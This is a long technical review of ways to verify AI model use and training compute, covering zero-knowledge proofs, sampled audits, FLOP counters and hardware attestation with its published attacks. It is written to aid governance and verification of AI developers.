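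In models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time, while all the matrix products with weights took only 4 to 6 seconds. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. If that rate holds, committing to a trillion-weight model would take roughly a day and a half on one A100, and a developer would have to do it only once for each finished model.

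Checking a proof is usually quick. zkLLMPoT's verifier takes less than half a second, and DeepProve's takes 1 to 4 seconds. In Xia and colleagues' tests of VeriLoRA, though, verification took 14% to 31% as long as proving, which would be a significant burden for a regulator with thousands of proofs to check.

Proofs of training began with far smaller models than proofs of inference. A 2023 system for logistic regression with about 1,000 weights took an hour to make commitments and another ten minutes to produce a 350 MB proof. Kaizen reached 10 million weights a year later, but it took 882 seconds to prove each step. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. VeriLoRA handles models a thousand times larger by proving low-rank adaptation, an easier kind of training to prove. The original weights stay fixed and only a small add-on changes, so the prover can reuse its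 commitment to the original weights at every step.

### Whether the fastest proofs hide the weights

Attestable's system supports up to 16,000 tokens of context, a sixteenth of Gemma 4 31B's normal limit. It converts the matrix products to 8-bit integers and computes the non-linear functions in floating point. The company calls the results preliminary and expects to improve them.

Attestable describes its proofs as zero-knowledge, but engineers often use that term for any short proof of a computation, including proofs that hide nothing. noze found that the company's post neither names the proof system nor gives the parameters behind its security claims. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the proofs would keep a developer's weights secret or only show that the computation was correct. The benchmark doesn't help, because it used Gemma, whose weights Google publishes.

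Anthropic more specifically calls FlashProve's proofs zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no live exchange with the verifier. This speed also comes from a test on an open model, since Meta has published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. But hiding the data usually adds little computation to a proof, so the figure is probably a fair guide to the proving speed for a secret model of the same design.

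By rough arithmetic, both systems have an overhead of around 100 times. A language model performs about two FLOP per weight for each token it processes, so Gemma 4 31B needs about 6.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token. An H100 performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second could process about 6,500 tokens per second, which is about 120 times Attestable's 53. Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights per token. The same calculation gives it an overhead of about 110 times. The equivalent figure for zkLLM on an A100 is about 2,000.

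These estimates compare proving with reading text. Generating text one token at a time uses the chip less efficiently, so the overhead compared with a live service could be lower.

FlashProve's result is also relevant to the memory limits that Xia and colleagues encountered. At one byte per weight, Llama 4 Maverick needs about 400 gigabytes, five times what an H100 can hold, so either the system feeds the weights through the chip in portions or other machines do part of the work. Only feeding the weights through in portions would show that a single chip's memory no longer limits the size of the model.

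### Eighteen days and $50 trillion

Two calculations are often used to represent the whole cost, and one of them is misleading. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. A language model makes one pass for each token it generates, so 2,000 passes at 803 seconds each take between 18 and 19 days. The same estimate adds 23 days for commitments, at 986 seconds per pass.

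A prover could do the job much faster. It needs to commit to the weights only once, which removes almost all of the 23 days. It can also run the prompt and finished answer through the model together and prove all the predictions at once, because a single pass computes the model's prediction at every position in the text. The 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens, so a prompt and answer that fit within that length take about 13 minutes. DeepProve and zkAgent also prove whole sequences. Proving a whole sequence at once works only if a single pass gives exactly the same numbers as generating the tokens one by one, which whole-number arithmetic guarantees but floating point does not.

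Proving every step of a frontier training run is still far too expensive. If the overhead were a factor of 500,000, proving a $100 million run would take $50 trillion worth of computing, more than the United States produces in a year. Overheads for large models are now well below that, but the proof would still cost $100 billion at VeriLoRA's factor of 1,000 and $10 billion at a factor of 100. Nobody has shown that the methods behind the fastest proofs of inference work as well for training.

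### Proving a small sample

A provider can also use spot checks with proofs, by committing to all its answers and proving only the ones the verifier picks. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Immaculate, which produces a full proof for each sampled request and ties the others to a chain of hashes. The average computation per request is proportional to the size of the sample.

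Proving only a random sample of tokens can keep the added compute small, even when each proof takes a lot of compute. Suppose proving one token takes a million times as much compute as generating it, and the verifier picks one token in a billion at random. The proofs then add 10^6 / 10^9, or 0.1%, to the provider's compute. A service that generates 10^13 tokens in a month would have to prove about 10,000 of them. If the provider falsified a billion tokens, the sample would include one of them on average, and the provider would have about a 37% chance of escaping detection. If it falsified five billion, that chance would fall below 1%.

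This calculation leaves out the context. A model generates each token from everything earlier in the conversation, so a proof that starts from the text has to cover all of it. With 10,000 tokens of context, each proof covers about 10,000 times as much computation, which raises the compute needed for proofs from 0.1% of the service's total to ten times that total.

The provider can avoid this by starting the proof from a committed intermediate state. For each token it processes, a model stores numbers called keys and values, which it reuses instead of processing the whole conversation again. The provider can commit to these numbers as the model generates them. If the verifier picks token 9,000, the provider proves only that the committed weights, given token 8,999 and the stored keys and values, produce token 9,000 and the correct new keys and values. A provider that used false keys and values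 would have to insert them at an earlier step, which the verifier was equally likely to pick.

The drawback is that each false step can now contain much more unchecked data. A token takes up two or three bytes, but its keys and values may take up about 30 kilobytes in a large model that stores them compactly. The verifier expects to catch roughly one in a billion false steps, so about 30 terabytes of unchecked output could pass before it catches one, instead of a few gigabytes.

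Whether 30 terabytes is too much depends on what the verifier wants to know. A customer who wants answers from the right model may tolerate a billion false steps out of 10^13, or one in 10,000. The amount matters more to a state that wants to stop a data centre from secretly training a model. At one byte per weight, 30 terabytes could hold about 30 full updates to a trillion-weight model, if the operator could move the data between groups of chips. Training a frontier model from scratch takes many thousands of updates, but compression would let the operator fit more updates into 30 terabytes.

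The commitments also add a storage burden. At 30 kilobytes per token, the keys and values for 10^13 tokens come to 300 petabytes. To avoid storing all of this, the verifier would have to choose what to check soon after the model generates the text, or the provider would have to be able to rerun a conversation and reproduce exactly the same numbers. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from a related system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and lets trusted hardware rerun a sample. The system slowed training by 11% to 36% and, for a 14-billion-weight model, stored between 179 and 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples.

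The assumed overhead of a million is not far off for a single step, though it may look outdated next to FlashProve. VeriLoRA takes 11.5 seconds to open the fixed weights of a 7-billion-weight model, however short the input. An A100 takes about a tenth of a millisecond per token when it processes many tokens together. For a proof about one token, the openings alone would thus mean an overhead of about 100,000. A system can report a much lower overhead when it spreads its fixed proving time over thousands of tokens.

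It may therefore be better to sample whole conversations than single steps. At an overhead of 100, the same 0.1% of compute would be enough to prove one conversation in 100,000. A cheating provider could falsify about 100,000 conversations before one of them was likely to be sampled. At 10,000 tokens each, that is again a billion tokens. But because these proofs start from the text, the provider doesn't have to commit to any keys and values, so the unchecked output is back to a few gigabytes.

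Sampling works less well for training if each proof covers a whole step. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, and proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it. Proving one step then takes 1% as much compute as the whole run, so 10% of the run's compute is enough to prove only ten steps. A developer who falsified 1% of the steps would escape detection about 90% of the time. The verifier needs to sample much smaller pieces, such as one layer's computation on a few examples, and the prover has to commit to the values that connect them. Xia and colleagues point to a proposal for frontier training in which the prover would make these commitments during the run.

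### What nobody has measured at frontier scale

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which the evidence did not cover until recently. FlashProve now covers inference in one open model of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues explain that in a live service, the sub-networks a token passes through can depend on which other customers' requests the chips are processing at the same time, because each sub-network has limited capacity. A proof of one customer's answer would then have to cover those other requests too, unless the provider changed how it assigns tokens to sub-networks.

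The tests also used short inputs by current standards. Going from 16,000 tokens to Gemma 4 31B's limit of 256,000 would multiply the number of attention scores by 256 in every layer that compares all tokens with one another. In zkLLMPoT, softmax already accounted for the largest share of the computation at 512 tokens. Developers may find ways to avoid this growth, but results at 16,000 tokens don't show how much computation a proof about a long document or a day's work by an AI agent would take.

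The evidence is thinnest for training. The largest models with measured proofs of training steps have 13 billion weights, and those proofs cover only low-rank adaptation on a single chip. Pre-training, the first and by far the most expensive stage of a model's development, changes every weight at every step, so the prover can't reuse its commitment to the weights. A frontier developer also spreads each step over thousands of chips, which exchange large amounts of data that the proof would have to cover. No system in the table or in Xia and colleagues' review has proved a full pre-training step of a large language model, mixture-of-experts or otherwise.

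Xia and colleagues propose a shared benchmark with fixed models, input lengths and training steps. Each group currently chooses these itself, along with its hardware and the run without a proof that it uses for comparison. The choice of comparison run alone can change a reported overhead by a factor of ten or more.

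## Designs for proving how much compute a training run used

Proving every step of a frontier training run takes far too much computation, so researchers have designed schemes in which the developer records the run as it happens and a verifier checks samples of the record. The researchers argue that engineers could build such a system and estimate what it would cost, but nobody has built a complete one.

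### Snapshots and transcripts

The approach goes back to Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022). In Shavit's scheme, firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights held in the chip's memory, and an inspector can read the fingerprint later. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

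An inspector picks chips at random and reads the fingerprints in their logs. The developer must match each fingerprint to the transcript of a training run. The verifier then picks a segment between two checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one. The retraining and comparison run on a small cluster that both sides trust, to protect the weights and data. Once the transcript has passed, the verifier can calculate the compute from the model's size and the number of training tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so a 100-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

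Suppose a forbidden run occupies 2,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips. An inspector who reads 230 chips at random has about a 99% chance of picking at least one of those 2,000. Because the inspector samples the chips instead of relying on the developer's log, they can detect a run the developer never recorded, if it used chips the inspector knows about. Shavit proposes tracking chip sales to limit the number of chips unknown to inspectors.

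The scheme relies on firmware that the developer can't alter. Rounding varies from one run to the next, so the verifier must accept a rerun whose result is close to the recorded checkpoint, and a forger can try to exploit that tolerance. Zero-knowledge proofs could have replaced the trusted cluster, but Shavit judged them too inefficient for long training runs of billion-weight models.

### Recording the run

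Three years later, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that such proofs could work after all if they covered only samples of the run. Their paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), presents a design for the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

The developer first has to make the run exactly reproducible by fixing the order in which the chips add numbers. The team measured how much this slowed training on one server with eight H100s and a 7-billion-weight model. The slowdown was 1.6% for training sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Most of it came from attention during the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change.

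Before training starts, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification describes one complete training step, including every layer, the rounding rules, the order of additions and how the chips exchange data. It stays private, though the length of the published record reveals the number of layers. A public checking program accepts only specifications built from a fixed list of operations, such as matrix products and attention. This gives the verifier some assurance that a hidden specification describes a neural network rather than a program that prints a prepared answer.

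To tie these files to real machines, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on these examples for one step from the starting weights and proves that it followed the specification.

The developer's chips fingerprint six arrays of numbers in each layer at every training step. The developer publishes the fingerprints in a chain, where each entry depends on the one before, so it can't change an old entry without being detected. The team estimates that this would slow training by 0.5% to 1.5% with well-optimised software, and by 1.6% to 3.3% with a simpler version.

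The developer supplies all of these fingerprints and could invent a consistent record while its chips did something else. The verifier therefore needs independent evidence. In the stronger version of the design, it installs network taps on the cables between servers to fingerprint the traffic. In the weaker version, the developer's programmable network cards fingerprint the traffic and sign the results. This version would be quicker to deploy, but the verifier would have to trust the cards' firmware and supply chain.

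The taps need the hash function SHA-256 because ordinary hardware can compute it fast enough to keep up with the network. The developer's chips instead use a hash function called Poseidon, because the proofs check entries against the chips' fingerprints thousands of times. Inside a proof, checking one entry against a hash tree takes about 150,000 equations with SHA-256 and about 1,500 with Poseidon.

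### Answering a challenge

The verifier chooses a secret random seed before training and commits to it. The verifier reveals the seed only after the developer can no longer change the record, and the seed then determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check.

For each chosen step, the developer reloads the stored weights, reruns the computation on its own chips and feeds the results to the checking program, which runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The program checks that each number matches its published fingerprint and that the stated operation, with the chip's floating-point rounding, produces it. If a number crossed the network, the program also looks for it in the tap's record. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and sees none of the weights or data.

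Sampling makes the proof affordable. The team's worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, a dense Meta model with 405 billion weights. Proving every multiplication in one training step would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations. Sampling 4,605 entries per matrix product, and fewer for attention, reduces that to about 2.6 × 10^13. The team expects 1,024 GPUs to prove these in seven hours for about $14,000. Checking a single operation would cost about $12.

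The team puts its overhead at roughly five orders of magnitude below the 500,000-fold figure from Baker and colleagues. Much of that difference arises because the team's method proves less, while the larger figure is for a proof of the whole run.

### The running FLOP counter

A developer can also commit in advance to a limit on total compute. Each proof of a step then includes a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t),

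and is valid only if F(t) is no higher than the limit. Suppose each step takes 10^20 FLOP and the limit is 8 × 10^24. Step 80,000 reaches the limit exactly, and the developer can't produce a valid proof for step 80,001. The chips can still carry on training, so the counter exposes a violation but doesn't prevent one.

The program calculates F_step from the specification and doesn't measure it on the chips, so the total is only as reliable as the evidence that the chips followed the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to use more compute than declared.

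| Method | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The committed weight arrays don't have the declared shape |
| More layers | The recorded outputs and gradients don't fit a network of the declared depth, and the taps record extra traffic |
| More data | Some inputs are missing from the committed dataset |
| More steps | The taps count more rounds of communication than the developer declared |

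These methods leave large traces, so a few checks can detect them. If a developer trains on twice the declared data, half of the sampled inputs will be missing from the committed dataset, and seven checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the developer trains on 10% more data than declared, the verifier needs 49 checks for the same chance. The team estimates that checking a claim about total compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

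A developer could also hide compute in the starting weights, a method the table omits. The developer commits to those weights, but the basic design doesn't show where they came from, so the counter measures only the compute of the recorded run, not all the compute used to make the model. The developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on an unreported run, present the result as the starting weights of a new run, and then use another 9 × 10^24 under full verification. The counter would show a total below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the model took 1.8 × 10^25. The team leaves the origin of the starting weights to a later upgrade. A natural remedy is to make the developer generate them from a public random seed, but the parties would first have to agree on exact rules for this, including how to round.

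### How firm the estimates are

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the total overhead would be about 2% to 10% of the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. None of these figures was measured on a working system.

The 1.6% to 8.2% figure for exact reproducibility comes from a test on a single server. Large runs also split individual matrix products among the chips in a server, and the only reproducible settings the team found for large messages cut the speed of that communication by 64% to 89%. The team proposes new software to avoid most of this loss and expects the effect on total training time to be small, but hasn't tested this. The estimated overhead of the proofs depends on a proving speed that the team says may be optimistic.

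The budget for challenges looks low too. The team suggests checking 10,000 single operations, 500 parts of layers, 100 six-layer chains and ten full steps, for a total of about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million run. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten full-step checks would miss all of them about 90% of the time. About 100 of the 10,000 small checks would land on a false step, but each examines only one of the step's thousands of operations, so they would reliably detect the problem only if a good part of the operations in each false step were wrong.

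To check general claims that the run followed its specification, the team budgets $7 million to $14 million in the worst case, for 500 to 1,000 full-step checks. That is 7% to 14% of the training budget, compared with the 0.33% given in the team's summary. If 1% of the steps were falsified, 1,000 checks would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 were false, the same number of checks would miss it 99% of the time.

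Even $14,000 for a full step may be far too low, because the calculation covers only 2,048 tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B correspond to about 16 trillion tokens. The team assumes 100,000 steps, which makes about 156 million tokens per step. A bigger step doesn't make the forward pass more expensive to check, since the number of sampled entries stays the same. But each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the step, so the proof of that sum grows with the step. On the team's assumptions, a proof of the whole step would take roughly 2,000 times as many equations. The verifier could instead check one chip's share of the gradient at a time, but would then sample only a tiny part of each step.

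Storage is another constraint. One copy of the model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so the last 100 steps fit in 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. If the verifier wants to pick from all 100,000 steps after the run ends, the developer has to keep 81 petabytes, or store occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them exactly. The team also describes a version in which the verifier checks the run in stages, before the developer deletes each batch of old records.

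### What the design leaves out

The design doesn't yet cover several common features of frontier training:

- In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would also have to commit to the choice of sub-networks for each token and prove that the model made it correctly.
- In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. The verifier would need evidence about how the model produced the attempts as well as how the developer scored them. If another model does the scoring, that model's training needs verifying too. The team suggests starting with mathematics and code, where a program can mark the answers.
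- Some runs span several data centres, and different parties may control the cables between them.
- Chips in the same server exchange data over internal links that a network tap can't observe. The team considers having protected code on the chips fingerprint this traffic, but says that Nvidia's current protection features offer neither the interface nor the speed.

The team lists these among thirteen open problems, and some of the others affect even a dense model at one site. The verifier has to know which bytes on the cable belong to which array to compare a tap's record with the developer's. Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for this, and the byte order changes with its settings. The design also does not rule out collusion between the developer and whoever controls the taps.

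Requiring exact reproducibility also creates a problem for honest developers, because faulty chips occasionally compute a wrong number without reporting an error. This happens about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, according to the studies the team cites, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. The verifier can't distinguish these errors from deliberate changes, so it has to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off its own changes as hardware faults.

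### Whether anyone has proved backpropagation

The team regards proving backpropagation in zero knowledge as the riskiest problem, because a fundamental obstacle there would force it to redesign the protocol. Backpropagation is the method that training uses to compute gradients, working backwards from the model's errors. The team writes that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with at least a million weights.

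Taken literally, that is wrong. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which proves complete training steps for a model ten times that size. *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) had already proved training steps at a similar scale. VeriLoRA, first presented as *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for far larger models.

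Elsewhere, the same work makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that the chips use. None of the three systems contradicts that. Kaizen and *zkDL* prove the training of much smaller networks, in exact arithmetic. VeriLoRA also uses exact arithmetic, and it omits much of the backward pass. In that pass, ordinary training computes two products for each weight matrix, one to pass the error to the layer below and one to determine how the matrix should change. VeriLoRA trains only a small add-on, so it can skip the second product for all the original matrices. Liao and colleagues also tested it on one training example at a time.

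The earlier systems therefore make the goal more plausible but do not reach it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a modest target of a proof for a transformer, the usual language model design, with at least a million weights. Every gradient in the proof must match the chip's result bit for bit.

### What a verified FLOP figure is worth

Even a perfect version of this system would bound the compute of only one declared run. A developer can still benefit from undeclared runs, either by reusing their weights or by training a small verified model on text generated by a larger undeclared one.

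Regulators use compute mainly as a proxy for what a model can do, but the compute needed for a given capability can fall as training methods improve. If better methods make training three times as efficient, a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP can produce a model that used to need 2.7 × 10^25. The verified figure would be correct and still below the EU's threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold to compensate, but it would need to know how quickly methods are improving, and much of that information is internal to the companies.

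Recent data from OpenAI suggest how fast this relationship may be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

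The loss curve alone doesn't show how much of the change came from better methods and how much from larger runs, which a FLOP counter would have recorded. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, while also using more compute. On either account, better methods contributed to the change, and a limit on compute wouldn't have registered their contribution.

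Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so its counter would not have included the compute behind that gain.

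Some developers would prefer to limit the loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes it as a common measure for safety standards at different companies, each of which would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning either, so a limit on it would give companies a reason to put more effort into that stage. Loss also doesn't follow other measures closely. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices lack the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from longer answers.

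Loss would probably be easier to verify than training compute. It depends only on the committed weights and an agreed test text, so the developer could prove it without a record of the training run, using the methods for proving inference, which take less computation. The verifier would still need to know that those weights belonged to the developer's strongest model. Compute is easier to plan for, because a developer can design a run to stay under a FLOP limit but can only forecast the loss until it has trained the model.

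## What hardware attestation shows, and how it has failed

Many data centre chips on sale today can produce an attestation, a signed report of the software they started with. The report comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the chip designed to stop the chip's operator from reading or altering the code that runs there.

In data centres, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, a computer defined in software that shares physical hardware with others. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single application. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to AI chips, and large companies already use it. Apple, for example, is working with Nvidia and Google to run some of its AI features on protected Blackwell chips in Google's cloud.

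### From power-on to signature

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a server is running the same model the auditor tested in March. The steps for checking this differ in detail between hardware makers, but they broadly match those described in Gloria Z (2026), *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a review written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

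1. The maker builds a secret key into each chip. In Nvidia's case, no software can read it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.
2. At power-on, the chip runs a small program from permanent memory. Under secure boot, this program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it.
3. Each stage hashes the next one, and the chip adds the result to a running record. If R is the record, s is the next stage and H is the hash function, the new record is H(R, H(s)). A change to any stage changes the final value, and software that loads later can't restore the old one.
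4. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs this number, the record and its firmware version, using a key that its built-in key vouches for. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report.
5. The auditor checks the signature and the maker's certificates, which confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
6. The auditor compares the record with the published fingerprint of software it has inspected.

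The AI chips produce their own reports, and the auditor checks these together with the main processor's report. Once everything matches, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights.

The record made at startup covers software but not the model's weights, which may take up terabytes and load later. A developer can tie the model to the attestation report by putting the weights' fingerprint in a configuration file that the record covers and writing the software to reject any other weights. The evidence about the model then depends on the software checking the weights correctly. Gloria Z warns that a careless check, such as one that runs too early in the loading process, could let two different models pass under one fingerprint even if the hash function is sound.

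If every check passes, the auditor can conclude that a genuine chip started this software and that the software loaded the weights with this fingerprint. This is strong evidence of the model's identity, provided the record covers everything that affects the model's behaviour. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that incomplete records were a major source of vulnerabilities. If an operator can turn off a safety filter through a setting outside the record, the attestation is the same whether the filter is on or off.

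The auditor also learns nothing about other virtual machines on the same server. An operator could attest one virtual machine that runs the approved model and run something else on a second. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre would perform 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work in about 100 days.

### What protection costs in speed

Confidential computing barely slows the arithmetic inside an AI chip. The delay comes from encrypting what passes between chips, including commands from the main processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 12 extra microseconds per command. One popular inference program sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

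Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, ran similar tests on other chips. The table compares both sets of results with Nvidia's own.

| Source | Chips | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, adapted software | About 1–3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, standard software | 30–40% of throughput |
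| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | Steps 11–13% longer; 24% with 8-bit numbers |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Inference, adapted software | 1–7.5% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Inference | From 1% to over 100% more time per token |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s or H200s | Fine-tuning | 18–32% of throughput |

All three sources sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to present it favorably. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that level, and the average loss was just under 4%.

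The two training results differ more than they appear to, because losing 18–32% of throughput means each step takes 22–48% longer. Different models and software probably explain much of the gap. Verma and Drean also ran each training test only once per mode. They found the largest losses in low-rank adaptation, where each step involves less arithmetic and fixed delays therefore take up a larger share of the time.

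Even the worst of these figures is small beside the roughly hundredfold overhead of the fastest zero-knowledge proofs.

### Terabyte models and training across racks

In May, *AViD Workshop 2026* described current confidential computing as typically unsuited to large-scale training or to running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Nvidia's protection then covered at most eight GPUs working together, and eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. Nvidia also sold Blackwell racks with 72 GPUs, but a comparison by Nvidia shows that the Grace processors in those racks don't support confidential computing.

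Nvidia's next generation of hardware removes much of the memory problem. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (January 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners would start selling Vera Rubin racks in the second half of the year. Nvidia describes each rack as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so a rack can hold about 20 terabytes, enough for a model with several trillion weights. Nvidia promises that a protected rack will run nearly as fast as an unprotected one, but the tests in the table all used earlier chips.

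Training across many racks is still an open problem. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need about 140 Vera Rubin racks, and the GPUs would have to exchange data across racks throughout the run. On the B200 servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU's memory and the network, so data has to pass through the main processor over an encrypted link that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. A new standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards communicate directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and driver support was not yet available for those servers in June 2026. None of the tests in the table used more than one server, so they don't show how much a frontier training run would slow down.

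### Attacks since 2025

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection that these reports depend on. The table lists attacks from late 2025 onwards. The 2026 entries come from Tom's Hardware and two 2026 articles in The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* and *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*.

| Attack | Published | Attacker | Products | Outcome |
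|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | October 2025 | Physical access, about $1,000 of equipment | Intel SGX on servers | Broke the protection |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Physical access, about $50 of equipment | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Broke the protection |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, indirectly Nvidia | Extracted secret keys |
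| Fabricked | April 2026 | Malicious cloud host, software only | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and altered protected memory, forged attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical access and control of the server | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Broke the protection |
| Mior | November 2026 | Malicious cloud host | AMD SEV-SNP | Exposed data, altered memory, forged attestations |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Malicious cloud host | AMD SEV-SNP | Exposed data |

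For verification, a forged attestation is worse than a data leak. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail team extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. An operator with such a key can produce a validly signed report about software that never ran. The attack was on Intel and AMD processors, but the team showed that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection, because Nvidia's AI chips depend on the main processor beside them to anchor the attestation.

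The makers treat software flaws and physical attacks differently. AMD's advisory on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, lists fixes from December 2025, four months before the researchers published. It gives the version numbers that appear in an attestation once the operator has installed the fix, so a verifier can reject unpatched machines. But neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, a physical attack, according to SC Media. Checking version numbers doesn't protect against a key stolen from a fully updated machine.

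AMD has sometimes offered mitigations for attacks outside its threat model (the attacks it undertakes to resist). In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD does this for another attack, which it considers outside the model because the attack needs physical access.

New software flaws also keep appearing. Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and had not yet fixed all of them (Kovacs 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*).

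### When the prover owns the building

Cloud companies designed confidential computing for customers who rent machines and worry about the cloud company's software and staff. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) makes the typical assumption that the company's administrators, network and storage are hostile, but that the company will not attack the hardware physically. This is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server. The cloud company has little to gain from one customer's records and could lose its business if caught, and locks and cameras deter individual employees.

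A verifier checking a developer or a rival state faces an opponent with much more to gain. The prover may own the building, employ the guards and control the cameras, so it could spend months taking a server apart without anyone noticing. Spending $1,000 on equipment is negligible next to a $100 million training run, and a state could afford far more elaborate attacks than those university researchers have published.

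Even a genuine report may come from a different machine than the verifier thinks. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert a connection from an attested server to a compromised one without the client noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that the attestation identifies the software but not the server's location. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems.

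*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence that a protected machine is inside a known data centre. This would reassure a customer who trusts the data centre's owner but do little for a verifier who suspects the owner.

### Whether rivals could rely on it

Gloria Z's case for attestation starts with commercial demand. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already build private AI services on TEEs, so they have their own reasons to fix security problems and let outsiders inspect their software. An auditor could request the same attestation reports that customers do. A company could also prove that its service applies agreed safeguards without revealing users' conversations. Zero-knowledge proofs of entire services are much further from practical use.

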